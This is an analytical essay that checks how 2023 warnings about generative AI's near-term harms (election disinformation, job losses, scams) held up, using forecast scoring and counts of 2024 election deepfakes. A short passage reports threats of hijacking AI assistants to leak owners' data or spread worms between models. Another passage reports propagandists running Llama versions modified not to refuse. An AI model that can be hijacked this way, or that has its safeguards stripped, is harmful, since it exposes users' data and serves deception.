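# How the 2023 Warnings About Generative AI's Near-Term Harms Held Up

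## What harms were predicted in 2023, and by whom?

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, audio or video on request. Most people first encountered it through ChatGPT, a chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022. Over the next year, researchers, executives and critics made many predictions about how the technology would soon affect elections, jobs, fraud and spam. Some predicted a flood of misinformation (false information) and disinformation (false information spread to deceive), and some predicted huge job losses. Others thought these fears were exaggerated or drew attention away from harms already under way. Many of the predictions can now be checked because they concerned events that have since taken place, such as the 2024 American election.

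### From ChatGPT to the extinction statement

ChatGPT runs on a large language model (LLM), a generative AI system that produces text. OpenAI ran its models on computers it controlled, so it could train them to refuse some requests and could shut out people who misused them. That kind of control began to look fragile in early March 2023, when someone leaked a copy of LLaMA, a new LLM from Facebook's owner, Meta. Meta had announced LLaMA about a week earlier and offered it to researchers who applied. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton computer scientists who write AI as Normal Technology, a newsletter about exaggerated claims for AI, described the reaction in *The LLaMA is out of the bag*. LLaMA was now the most capable LLM that anyone could download, and many experts feared an explosion of scams and disinformation.

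OpenAI released GPT-4, a more powerful model, later that month. In *Political Disinformation and AI*, the security expert Bruce Schneier thought LLMs were "uniquely suited to Internet-era propaganda", but added that nobody yet knew how effective they would be.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on catastrophic risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March. The letter called on every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not agree to one quickly. More than 1,000 people, including Elon Musk, signed within days, and the count later passed 31,000. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) explained that systems already on the market could stay there.

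Four questions in the letter shaped much of the later debate. Two are about harms that ordinary people might notice soon: "Should we let machines flood our information channels with propaganda and untruth?" and "Should we automate away all the jobs, including the fulfilling ones?" The other two are about nonhuman minds that might replace humanity and about losing control of civilization. All four are about what people should allow, so they cannot turn out false as predictions. The letter does make one outright forecast, in a list of policy proposals, where it refers to "dramatic economic and political disruptions (especially to democracy) that AI will cause".

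On 1 May the New York Times published an interview with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind these systems. Fortune (2023) reported that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. His immediate concern was that false photos, videos and text would flood the internet until the average person would "not be able to know what is true anymore", in the Times's words as reproduced by Truth or Fiction. The German broadcaster DW reported that he also feared AI would make jobs obsolete.

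The American news site Axios took his departure as the occasion to ask developers, researchers and regulators for their most plausible disaster scenarios. Axios' *AI experts warn of looming catastrophes* lists five:

1. Cyberattacks multiply, because the right prompts now yield working malicious code. Dario Amodei, chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, named this as his biggest near-term worry.
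2. Scams get sharper. Fraudsters draw on social media posts to write convincing personal appeals, and deliver them in the faked voices of friends and relatives.
3. Disinformation gains force as algorithms tune it and large platforms distribute it, and the public can no longer separate fact from fiction.
4. Surveillance tightens, with AI predicting the behavior of whole populations from camera footage and personal data.
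5. Strongmen use the same mass data collection to anticipate and defuse public anger without democratic debate.

The reporters marked scams and disinformation as already happening, so those two entries are claims that the harms would grow. The entries on surveillance and strongmen are based mostly on face recognition and data analysis, which are older than generative AI. Job losses appear only in a note under disinformation, about displaced workers who might turn to violent protest or isolationist politics.

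Two weeks later, on 16 May, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman testified before a US Senate subcommittee. Senator Richard Blumenthal opened the hearing by playing a clone of his own voice reading remarks that ChatGPT had written. Senator Josh Hawley asked whether campaigns or foreign governments could use LLMs to predict what voters think and then steer them. Altman called this one of his "areas of greatest concern", according to the transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). He was most troubled by "interactive disinformation", in which a chatbot tries to influence each person one to one, and he noted that the country would hold an election the next year. But he also expected people to adapt, as they had learned to suspect Photoshopped images after being fooled for a while. He said this would be similar, "but on steroids". He did not name a quantity or outcome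 that anyone could later use to tell whether the danger had arrived.

Altman was much calmer about employment. He thought GPT-4 would "entirely automate away some jobs" and that better ones would appear. Blumenthal called the displacement of millions of workers perhaps his biggest nightmare. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology at New York University who testified beside Altman, doubted that new jobs would replace lost ones this time, as they had in the past. He would not say when that pattern might break, and said it could take ten years or a hundred.

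The last warning of the season, a one-sentence statement released on 30 May, called for reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Altman, Amodei, Hinton and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among the signers. Goudarzi (2023), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, counted more than 350 signers.

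### Three positions on near-term harm

Most of those who feared catastrophe also feared nearer-term harms. Hinton, Altman and Amodei all signed the extinction statement within a month of warning about fake content, elections or cyberattacks. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, spoke in its press release of "immediate AI risks like malicious use, misinformation, and disempowerment". The statement's preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), refers to "a broad spectrum of important and urgent risks". Marcus, who had signed the pause letter, insisted in *The Open Letter Controversy* that many of his fellow signers worried "at least as much about short-term risk". Their near-term warnings were usually only a sentence or two long, without dates or amounts.

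A second group held that talk of extinction was part of the problem. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on LLMs cited in the pause letter, objected to the letter. They agreed with some of its recommendations, such as watermarks to distinguish synthetic media from real, but said "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these, according to the statement in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. The DAIR Institute's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* describes the harms they cared about as "real and present" and attributes them to what people and corporations did with automated systems.

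Bender, a linguist, and Alex Hanna, a researcher at the same institute, gave the fullest list that August in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They named wrongful arrests, discrimination in housing and health care, wage theft by management software, and pornographic deepfakes (realistic fake images or video made with AI). Most of the article described existing harms, but two passages look forward. They wrote that employers were laying off people in stable jobs and rehiring them at lower pay to correct AI output. They also called synthetic text a "noxious and insidious pollutant of our information ecosystem" that would make trustworthy sources harder to find as it accumulated. Hinton made a similar prediction about the internet, though Bender and Hanna disagreed with him about superhuman machines and whom to blame.

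The philosopher Seth Lazar, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard and Narayanan made a milder version of the case on the day of the extinction statement. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), they argued that a "rogue human" with AI's help would probably do whatever a rogue AI might do, and much sooner. They expected existing systems to worsen inequality, and expected governments and companies to use them against individual freedom.

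The third group consisted of sceptics who doubted some of the near-term harms. In their piece on the LLaMA leak, Narayanan and Kapoor noted that slightly weaker models had been freely available for years. Experts had long forecast a wave of malicious use, but the two knew of no documented case outside a research study. They did find misuse by people trying to save time or make money: students cheating on homework, bot-written submissions swamping a science fiction magazine, and search engine spam. Unusually for that year's debate, they also said what would count as evidence. If there were still no malicious cases in the next few months, now that LLaMA had leaked, people should rethink the risk. "We could be wrong about this," they added, and named Marcus as someone likely to have good counterarguments. They were less sceptical about personalized chatbot conversations, which they thought were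 probably the biggest threat from LLMs for both disinformation and fraud. Altman told the Senate nearly the same thing two months later.

*Misinformation reloaded?* (2023) presented the academic version of the sceptical case. In it, Simon, Altay and Mercier responded to three fears about AI. The first was that AI would increase the amount of misinformation. They replied that demand limits its consumption. Plenty was already online, but the average user saw very little of it, and a small, very active minority consumed most of it. The second fear was that AI would produce better-looking fakes. They saw little cause for alarm here too, because Photoshop had existed for decades, most people got their news from a few mainstream outlets, and AI could also improve reliable journalism. The appeal of misinformation would have to grow 20 to 100 times more than the appeal of reliable news to tip the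 balance toward misinformation. The third fear was that AI would tailor messages to each reader. They replied that evidence on political advertising suggested that the effects would be small, because persuading people is hard.

Simon and his colleagues drew most of this evidence from rich democracies with competitive media, and they conceded that the effect might be larger elsewhere. Their conclusion was narrower than their subtitle, which called the fears "overblown". They warned that the alarm over misinformation could overshadow other problems with generative AI, such as nonconsensual pornography, identity theft and scams.

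### Narayanan and Kapoor's reply to the pause letter

*A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, published by AI Snake Oil within days of the letter, gave the clearest statement of rival predictions. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the signers that misinformation, labor and safety were three of the main risks of AI, but argued that on each topic the signers had chosen a "speculative" harm and passed over a "real" one.

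On misinformation, the signers feared that propagandists would automate their work. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that distributing falsehoods had always been harder than producing them. They expected the harm to come from careless use, because an LLM generates plausible statements whether or not they are true, and people tend to over-rely on automated systems (automation bias). Their example was the technology site CNET, which used an automated tool to draft 77 financial advice articles and later found errors in 41 of them. Simon, Altay and Mercier were also sceptics, but they saw no clear way for the mistakes of well-meaning users to become a significant risk to society.

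The speculative harm to labor was that LLMs would make all jobs obsolete. The signers had cited OpenAI's own report on GPT-4 as evidence of "human-competitive" systems, and the model had drawn attention for its scores on the bar exam and the medical licensing exam. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that tests designed for humans are a poor guide to how useful an LLM is at work. They called the letter "criti-hype", criticism that repeats the seller's boasts. They predicted that the real effect would be a shift of power from workers to a few companies. Image generators already drew on artists' work without payment or credit, and the workers who filtered toxic material out of ChatGPT had earned less than two dollars an hour. This forecast is plausible but hard to check, because nobody publishes an agreed index of power the way statistical agencies publish monthly job counts.

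On safety, Narayanan and Kapoor contrasted the long-term fear of losing control of AI with security flaws in existing chatbots. Users had already gotten nearly every chatbot on the market to reveal confidential details. They warned that once companies connected LLMs to real applications, attackers might hijack a personal assistant to reveal its owner's data or shut down systems, or might release worms that spread from one LLM to another. They argued that a pause on training would not address these problems, because none of them required a more capable model. In any case, a compressed version of LLaMA, with abilities similar to those of the older GPT-3, already ran on a 2020 MacBook. They wanted governments to regulate each application through product safety and consumer protection law.

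These harms fit the labels "speculative" and "real" less neatly than the essay's headings imply. CNET's errors and the low wages already existed in March 2023, but hijacked assistants and LLM worms were still forecasts, like the flood of propaganda. The harms in each pair are also not mutually exclusive. Careless error and deliberate propaganda could both grow, or neither could, so evidence for one is not by itself evidence against the other.

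### Forecasts that cut across the camps

These claims have to be scored one at a time. Grouping people by camp would misjudge many of them, because their views on catastrophe were a poor guide to their views on propaganda. Marcus is the clearest example. He has spent years arguing that LLMs are unreliable and overrated, and he did not believe they were close to human-level general intelligence. He did not sign the extinction statement, and told an interviewer in the Taipei Times (2023) that he was "not personally that concerned about extinction risk, at least for now".

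Yet no one warned more strongly about false information than Marcus. In December 2022, days after ChatGPT appeared, he wrote in *AI's Jurassic Park moment* that society was "almost certain to be overrun by a tidal wave of misinformation". His argument was based on cost: Russian troll farms had spent more than a million dollars a month during the 2016 election, while a custom-trained LLM could now be had for less than $500,000, and the price would keep falling. He thought the models' tendency to make things up would not deter propagandists, because a campaign meant to confuse people needs volume, not consistency. He believed the wave had first hit Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers that had just banned ChatGPT's answers after a deluge of wrong ones. But those answers came from people using a new tool carelessly, so they fit Narayanan and Kapoor's account at least as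 well as his.

The December essay was mainly about how much false material there would be. By spring Marcus was predicting its consequences, which is a much stronger claim. In April he said in Marketplace's *Without AI regulation, the "information apocalypse" looms, expert says* (2023) that the 2024 election was "going to be a train wreck", though he also acknowledged that misinformation might already have risen and that "we don't really know". By June he was predicting that elections would go to whoever was better at spreading disinformation.

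Scott Alexander has long taken seriously the possibility that AI could end in catastrophe, but in early 2023 he wrote on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that he doubted what he called the chatbot propaganda apocalypse. He argued that anti-vaccine writers already produced more than most people would ever read, and that a million chatbots imitating them would not change how much of it reached anyone. He took more seriously the idea of bots that befriend people online for months and then slip in a political message, but he expected this to happen "to a very limited degree or not at all". He reasoned that users already ignore strangers, that platforms would have strong reasons to demand proof of humanity, and that anyone who discovered that a friend was an advertisement would hate the advertiser. He gave probabilities for several versions of the claim, to be checked in 2030. He also conceded that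 there would surely be some well-known cases of chatbots causing mischief.

Alexander himself guessed that deceptive chatbots would mainly do what spambots already did, which was promote cryptocurrency scams. His prediction was similar to the second item on the Axios list. Simon, Altay and Mercier had also named scams among the problems that the panic over misinformation might hide.

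## How can a loosely worded warning be scored?

The pause letter's question about a flood of "propaganda and untruth" had no date, unit or amount. Older forecasts often have the same gaps. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) tried to learn from past predictions for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Readers can check the 1977 forecast that American cars would average 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000, but not the 1964 forecast that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, because it included no standard for how accurate a reliable forecast must be. Luu graded famous futurists in *Futurist predictions* and found John Naisbitt's predictions too vague to score and most of Jacque Fresco's too far in the future to judge.

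Muehlhauser allowed one exception, which is that a vague forecast can still be scored fairly if every reasonable reading of it leads to the same verdict. Otherwise, the scorer has to choose a more precise meaning for it.

### Five choices and six verdicts

Turning a warning into a checkable statement takes five choices:

1. The claim: one sentence about the world, with any "should" removed and separate predictions split apart.
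2. The date: the author's own, or that of the event the author named, such as the 2024 election. A bare "soon" gets until the end of 2025, which is generous.
3. The measure: something that people actually count.
4. The threshold: the amount at which the claim becomes true.
5. The counterfactual: what would have happened without generative AI. Russian troll farms were busy in 2016, so Russian propaganda in 2024 is not in itself evidence about AI.

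The claim then gets one of six verdicts.

| Verdict | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Borne out | The harm reached the threshold by the claim's date |
| Borne out late | The harm reached the threshold after that date but before the scoring date |
| Overstated | The date has passed and the harm fell clearly short |
| Understated | The harm went well beyond what the claim allowed for |
| Not yet due | The claim's date is later than the scoring date |
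| Cannot be scored | Reasonable readings conflict, or the necessary data do not exist |

Each claim gets two verdicts, one based on the evidence available at the end of 2025 and one based on what was known by December 2026. They can differ because the harm occurred between those dates, or because someone published a better measurement of what had already happened.

A scorer who chooses a threshold after learning the outcome can pick the number that favors one side. The best protection is to state the threshold next to the verdict and to admit when another reasonable threshold would change the verdict.

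A threshold also protects sceptics from a bias that Alexander described in Astral Codex Ten's *From Nostradamus To Fukuyama* (2022). People who predict that little will happen get no credit when they are right, but plenty of mockery when something does happen. One of his examples was Marcus, who doubted AI progress. If only one of fifty predicted breakthroughs arrived, Marcus would have been right 49 times and would still look foolish. With a threshold, one famous deepfake would not be enough to confirm a warning about a flood of them.

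### The pause letter's flood, scored three ways

The letter's question contains at least three predictions: that machines would produce a lot of propaganda (volume), that this propaganda would make up much of the content in circulation (share), and that it would change what people think or do (effect).

The claim about volume is the easiest to score. OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) described five operations the company had shut down: two from Russia, one each from China and Iran, and one run by an Israeli firm. All five used its models to produce more text, with fewer language errors, than their staff could have managed alone. The staff's unaided output is the counterfactual for scoring the claim. If the threshold is several documented operations, the claim was borne out well before the end of 2025.

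Scoring a claim about AI's share of the web requires an estimate for the web as a whole. Suppose the claim is that at least a tenth of web pages would contain AI text by the end of 2025. It could not be scored at that date, because the available studies covered only new articles or particular kinds of site. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) later provided an estimate based on 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. It estimated that about 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, and that the share had grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025. A straight line between those dates gives about 19% at the end of 2025. The claim can therefore be scored as borne out rather than late, because the estimated share was above a tenth by the deadline. If the claim had said at least half,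 it would be scored as overstated.

This measure is looser than the letter's wording because it counts a dog walker's home page polished with ChatGPT the same as a fake newspaper. It also measures the share of pages with AI text rather than how much of that text people read. Visokay and colleagues found AI text on 27.5% of pages from the least-linked sites but only 11.6% from the most-linked. However, some early evidence on falsehoods specifically suggested no "overwhelming flood" of generated content, while real images taken out of context remained a problem. That evidence came from Community Notes, the corrections that users attach to misleading social media posts, and was discussed at a 2024 Brookings Institution panel covered by Government Technology.

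Effect depends most on the counterfactual and is the hardest of the three to measure. Investigators often use the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 according to how far an influence operation spreads, though a story can spread widely without changing anyone's mind. None of the five operations OpenAI reported scored above 2, meaning that they posted on several platforms but did not break into real communities. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) covers a more successful Russian network, which set up more than 300 websites that year and whose stories routinely reached 3 or 4. Even for this network, publishing more did not necessarily mean reaching more people. Of 35 new sites aimed at Americans, 29 had only republished rewritten news. The network's own fabrications often involved fake whistleblowers, and friendly influencers spread them,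 so machine-written articles do not fully explain its reach.

| Claim, due by the end of 2025 | Measure and threshold | Without generative AI | Verdict, end of 2025 | Verdict, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume: propagandists publish more by using AI | Several documented operations | What their staff could write unaided | Borne out | Borne out |
| Share: AI text is common on the web | A tenth of pages | Near zero, as before 2022 | Cannot be scored | Borne out |
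| Effect: AI-made falsehoods change what many people believe or do | A measurable shift in opinion or behavior | The same public without AI-made falsehoods | Cannot be scored from reach alone | Cannot be scored from reach alone |

Studies of voters could still settle the question in the last row. Until then, anyone who says the letter was right about the flood has to specify what they mean by "flood".

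### Alexander's probabilities

Alexander put a probability on each prediction in his February 2023 post on Astral Codex Ten, which was unusual among that year's forecasts. Each prediction can therefore be given a Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the prediction came true and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% to everything always scores 0.25.

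| Prediction for 2030 | Probability | Score if true | Score if false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 10% of his readers will report a good friend of more than a month who was, or probably was, secretly a chatbot | 95% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 |
| Humans will write most of the top ten politics blogs on Substack | 90% | 0.0100 | 0.8100 |
| The median reader will guess that at most 5% of the accounts they follow on Twitter are secretly chatbots | 85% | 0.0225 | 0.7225 |
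| The same, with at most 1% | 60% | 0.1600 | 0.3600 |
| AI will be unable to match one of his better posts (75th percentile) | 45% | 0.3025 | 0.2025 |

The penalty for being wrong at 95% confidence is 361 times the penalty for being right. Squaring the gap between forecast and outcome also rewards forecasters for stating their true confidence. Lower scores are better, and someone who is 95% sure and says so can expect a score of 0.0475, while someone equally sure who rounds up to 100% can expect 0.05.

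The Brier score grades each prediction, while calibration is measured across the whole set. About 19 in 20 of the things a well-calibrated person calls 95% likely should happen. As Muehlhauser pointed out, a forecaster who is right half the time is well calibrated if they claimed 50% confidence but overconfident if they claimed 90%. Alexander's five predictions are too few to test calibration, and two of them overlap, since a median guess of 1% or less is also 5% or less. Muehlhauser also warned against comparing scores across subjects, because some things, like the weather, are easier to forecast.

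None of the five predictions is due yet. Alexander plans to settle the first by asking his readers in 2030, unless the answer is obvious by then. He plans to judge the last himself, and it could be decided early, because an AI that can match his posts before 2030 is unlikely to lose that ability by then.

Most other claims from 2023 can be judged against what happened, but they can't be given a Brier score because they don't include a number. People made them in open letters, Senate testimony and interviews, where nobody asks for a probability or plans to check back. Muehlhauser found much the same in older forecasting exercises, where forecasters tended to write "possibly" or "likely" if they mentioned confidence at all. Marcus's "almost certain" about the tidal wave of misinformation comes closest to a figure, but it could mean 90% or 99%. If the wave never came, his Brier score would be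 0.81 at 90% and 0.98 at 99%.

### Is malicious use harder to see?

Alexander's 95% prediction has a weakness, because a chatbot that nobody ever detects counts in his favor. Matt Salganik, a colleague of Narayanan and Kapoor, raised the general problem in questions that they published under their AI as Normal Technology post about the LLaMA leak. He asked whether malicious use, of which they had found almost none, might be harder to detect than careless use. He noted that wildlife biologists give extra weight to sightings of species that are hard to spot.

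*Estimating Population Abundance Using Sightability Models* describes how biologists correct their counts for animals they don't see. They first run trials with marked animals to learn how often observers miss them, then divide later counts by the chance of detection. If observers see 10 herds and each herd had a 25% chance of being seen, the estimate is 40. Investigators of covert propaganda would need a list of secret operations to find out what fraction they usually catch, and nobody has such a list.

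Narayanan and Kapoor called the idea possible but implausible. They replied that software for detecting AI text was unreliable on a single document but worked much better across many documents, and that evading it might cost more than writing the text by hand.

Kapoor and Narayanan had a point about aggregates, since a detector's error rates can be used to estimate how much of a collection is AI text. OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) reports that the company's detector caught 26% of AI text and wrongly flagged 9% of human text. If the tool flags 10% of the documents in a collection, those rates imply that about 6% are AI text. But the estimate is very sensitive to the false alarm rate. If that rate were 7% instead of 9%, the same 10% would imply about 16%. OpenAI withdrew the tool in July 2023 because of its low accuracy. By then Kapoor and Narayanan had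 themselves called such classifiers "inaccurate" in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *How to Prepare for the Deluge of Generative AI on Social Media*.

Detectors did poorly in a field trial that spring. *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (Yang and Menczer, 2023) describes 1,140 Twitter accounts that appeared to use ChatGPT to promote cryptocurrency and suspicious websites. Yang and Menczer found the network, which they named fox8, only because some accounts had accidentally posted ChatGPT's refusals, including the phrase "as an AI language model". They then built a bot test on OpenAI's detector and tried it on 1,986 random accounts. It labeled 815 as bots, but when they checked the 250 highest scorers by hand, only a few looked suspicious. They called fox8 "the tip of the iceberg" because other operators might be more careful.

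That is a reasonable guess, though no one knows how much has gone undetected. Yang and Menczer also expected operators to switch to models without safeguards and stop giving themselves away. The Russian network CopyCop did switch, according to Recorded Future, probably to versions of Meta's Llama 3 modified not to refuse requests. It still published articles with the model's notes about its rewriting left at the end. Recorded Future's analysts suspect that removing the safeguards made the models worse at following instructions. Salganik's worry was sound, but careless operators have remained easier to catch than expected.

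### What would have passed Narayanan and Kapoor's test?

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that if reports of malicious use stayed "conspicuously absent in the next few months", that "should make us rethink the risk". They did not say how many months they meant, how many reports would end the absence, or whether the malicious use had to involve LLaMA.

On a broad reading, the absence ended within five months. Yang and Menczer published in July 2023. In August, *Threat Actors are Interested in Generative AI, but Use Remains Limited* (Cantos, Riddell and Revelli, 2023), written for the security firm Mandiant, reported that influence operations were increasingly using AI-generated images and video, though hackers were making little use of AI to break into systems. A forecast that the absence would continue would therefore count as understated.

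Given the leak of LLaMA, the warning could be read more narrowly, as covering only malicious users who run a downloadable language model. Neither report meets that condition. fox8 appeared to use ChatGPT, and the registration dates of its websites show that it was being set up in February, before the leak. Recorded Future's evidence on CopyCop does fit, but it came two and a half years after the post and involved a later model. On this reading, the right forecast for 2023 would have been that no such misuse would be reported, and the fear of misuse was confirmed only later.

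A lack of public reports would also have been weaker evidence than the test implied. A reader commenting on AI as Normal Technology objected that it ignored large operations that nobody detects. How much this matters depends on how likely detection is. Suppose someone initially sees a 50% chance that malicious use is widespread. If widespread use had an 80% chance of producing a public report within months, the lack of one should lower that estimate to about 17%. If the chance of a report were only 20%, the estimate should fall only to about 44%.

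The test also had a deeper flaw. Narayanan and Kapoor's main argument, that lies are harder to spread than to produce, is about the effect of misuse, but reports of misuse show only that it exists. The fox8 accounts had 74 followers on average, many of them other fox8 accounts. Finding them meant that misuse had now been reported, but it did little to weaken the argument.

### How incidents, complaints and detector hits err

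Counts of incidents are usually too low, because they include only what someone noticed and publicized. They also treat very different things as equal. The OECD's *AI-Powered Russian Disinformation Network Expands with Hundreds of Fake News Sites* (2025), an entry in a database built from press coverage, records CopyCop's hundreds of sites as one incident, and a single hoax image could also count as one. Counts can also overstate growth in misuse, because they can rise as reporters take more interest in AI even if misuse does not increase.

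Complaints leave out victims who are ashamed to report, never realize they were fooled, or can't tell whether AI was involved. Loss figures also leave out failed attempts, such as a case Kapoor and Narayanan described in which parents received a $1 million ransom demand backed by a clone of their daughter's voice, but learned she was safe before they paid. These gaps make counts of AI fraud too low. Attributing every new fraud complaint to AI would make the count too high, because some of those crimes would have happened anyway.

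At OpenAI's published error rates, a detector's raw count of AI texts is too high when less than about 11% of the texts are AI-written, because false alarms outnumber misses. Above that share, misses outnumber false alarms and the count is too low. Visokay and colleagues corrected for both errors. They estimated false alarms from pages published before 2022, when almost nobody was publishing AI text, and misses from texts of known origin. These samples serve the same purpose as the biologists' marked animals, which is why researchers can now estimate the share of AI text on the open web with some confidence, but not the number of covert operations.

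## How much AI-made disinformation appeared in elections?

In 2023, Altman reminded senators that Americans would vote the next year, and Marcus expected a "train wreck". These warnings can be checked against 2024, when 50 countries held competitive national elections. The amount of AI-made disinformation, and its share of all election falsehoods, can be measured without knowing whether any of it changed a vote.

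### The forecasts for 2024

In rankings published by the World Economic Forum in January 2024, experts named misinformation and disinformation the top global risk for the next two years. The Forum wrote that AI was "amplifying manipulated and distorted information that could destabilize societies", a line that Kapoor and Narayanan later quoted in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*. When the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023, 86% said that the spread of false information, for example through deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern.

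The ranking compares the severity of misinformation with that of dangers such as war and extreme weather, and the survey shows how many researchers were worried, not what they expected to see, so neither result can be checked directly. Marcus's "tidal wave of misinformation" is closer to a measurable claim. It implies a large volume of AI-made falsehoods, and probably also that they would make up a large share of what voters saw. Narayanan and Kapoor had forecast that no such wave would come.

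### Counting the AI fakes of 2024

The technology magazine WIRED collected known uses of AI in that year's elections around the world. Kapoor and Narayanan reviewed all 78 cases and found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. Candidates or their supporters had used AI for campaigning in 22 cases, and in 19 of those they were apparently just trying to improve their materials. A Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a clone of it to talk to voters. Venezuelan journalists had AI avatars read the news so that the government could not punish the presenters.

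Kapoor and Narayanan classed chatbots' wrong answers to voters' questions as "not deceptive," so that group can include harmful cases. Four of the 39 deceptive cases were financial scams that used politicians' faces, which leaves 35 cases of political deception worldwide. At least one video in WIRED's collection turned out to show a hired actor. Kapoor and Narayanan were also judging their own forecast, and classifying intent is a matter of judgment. Still, a stricter reader would have to reclassify a great many cases as deceptive before the total amounted to a flood.

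Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged that WIRED's list might have gaps and pointed to a second list, with 133 entries, that the German Marshall Fund, a policy institute, had started compiling in September 2023. The similar size of the two lists is some reassurance, though neither could include fakes that nobody reported.

The International Panel on the Information Environment, a scientific organization based in Switzerland, reviewed news coverage of elections in 50 countries. IPIE (2025) found at least one incident involving generative AI in 40 of them (80%). Nine in ten incidents involved making content such as images, audio or social media posts. Candidates and parties were behind 25% of the incidents and foreign actors behind 20%, while 46% had no known source. The panel classified 69% of the incidents as having a harmful role in the election.

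The panel's 69% measures harm, while Kapoor and Narayanan's half measures deception, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. A chatbot that gives a voter the wrong polling date, for example, is harmful without being deceptive. The panel also worked from media reports, and journalists are more likely to write about a faked confession than about a well-translated leaflet. Its consulting scientist, Inga Trauthig, described the harmful incidents as ones "portrayed" that way.

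Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, counted only AI fakes and disinformation that went viral. They found 16 in the British general election of July 2024, and 11 in the European Parliament and French elections combined. VICE reported that they had found almost no evidence of an effect on the results. Daniel Schiff, Kaylyn Schiff and Christina Walker of Purdue University kept a database of political deepfakes. *‘Not the AI election’* (Tuquero, 2024), an article for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, reported that most incidents in the database were satire, followed by deepfakes meant to damage someone's reputation.

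These lists contain only AI-made material, so they can't show what share of election falsehoods AI produced. Measuring that share requires collecting falsehoods of every kind and checking which ones used AI. The News Literacy Project, an American nonprofit that teaches people to judge news, did this for the 2024 US election and found generative AI in about 6% of its examples. Tuquero reported a lower figure for Meta's platforms from Nick Clegg, the company's president for global affairs, who wrote that AI content about elections, politics and social topics made up "less than 1% of all fact-checked misinformation".

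As Clegg worded it, Meta's figure of under 1% compares AI content on political and social topics with fact-checked misinformation on all topics, which could include miracle cures and celebrity hoaxes. AI's share of political misinformation alone could therefore have been higher. Fact-checkers also review only a fraction of what people post, and Meta had an interest in a low number. Still, the figure would have to be very wrong for AI-made disinformation to have been widespread.

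### How AI fakes could be both widespread and rare

In the spring of 2025, there was data behind both the claim that AI had disrupted elections in four-fifths of countries and the claim that it accounted for almost none of the misinformation. The first figure counts countries with any AI incident, while the second measures AI's share of all falsehoods. If 50 countries each had 1,000 election falsehoods, and AI produced ten of the thousand in 40 countries and none in the rest, then 80% of the countries would have AI incidents, but AI's share of the falsehoods would be 0.8%. Doubling the number of AI fakes in each affected country would leave the 80% figure unchanged.

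Counting countries shows how far a technology has spread, but it is a poor measure of how often voters encountered it. The 69% is a share of AI incidents, so it doesn't show what proportion of all election falsehoods AI made.

News coverage probably widened the gap, because reporters in 2024 were more interested in a deepfake than in another miscaptioned photograph. The novelty of deepfakes also let politicians dismiss real material as fake, an effect that counts of AI-made content don't include. Donald Trump falsely said that a photograph of a crowd at a Kamala Harris rally was AI-generated, and Mark Robinson, the Republican candidate for governor of North Carolina, blamed AI for offensive comments that CNN had traced to him.

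### The comparison with cheap fakes

Most of the misleading media in these elections was made without AI. The News Literacy Project found cheap fakes seven times as often as AI-generated content. If that ratio and the 6% describe the same collection, cheap fakes were about 42% of it, and roughly half the falsehoods were plain claims in text or speech. Kapoor and Narayanan cite an Indian fact-checker who reviewed about ten times as many cheap fakes and conventional edits as deepfakes. In Bangladesh the ratio was more than 20 to 1.

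The techniques were simple. Someone cut the word "not" from a video of the Indian opposition leader Rahul Gandhi saying that Narendra Modi would not win. Someone else slowed down Harris's speech until she seemed to slur. A video accusing Harris of a hit-and-run used an actor. Schneier told Tuquero that the two biggest false stories in the last weeks of the American campaign, about Haitian immigrants eating pets and about federal hurricane relief, did not need AI to spread. AI images of threatened cats and dogs came after Trump and his running mate had told the pet story.

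Kapoor and Narayanan also estimated what it would have cost to make the same content without AI in each of the 39 deceptive cases, using a Photoshop expert, a video editor or a voice actor. No estimate exceeded a few hundred dollars. This comparison, which most reporting on deepfakes left out, supports their view that the cost of production was not holding propagandists back.

The fact that someone could have made a piece of disinformation at the old price of $300 doesn't show that anyone would have. A prankster might spend $1 but not $300, and the price matters more to someone who wants a thousand versions than to someone who wants one. But if the old price had been the main obstacle, disinformation should have surged in 2024 after the price fell, and nobody who counted cases found a surge.

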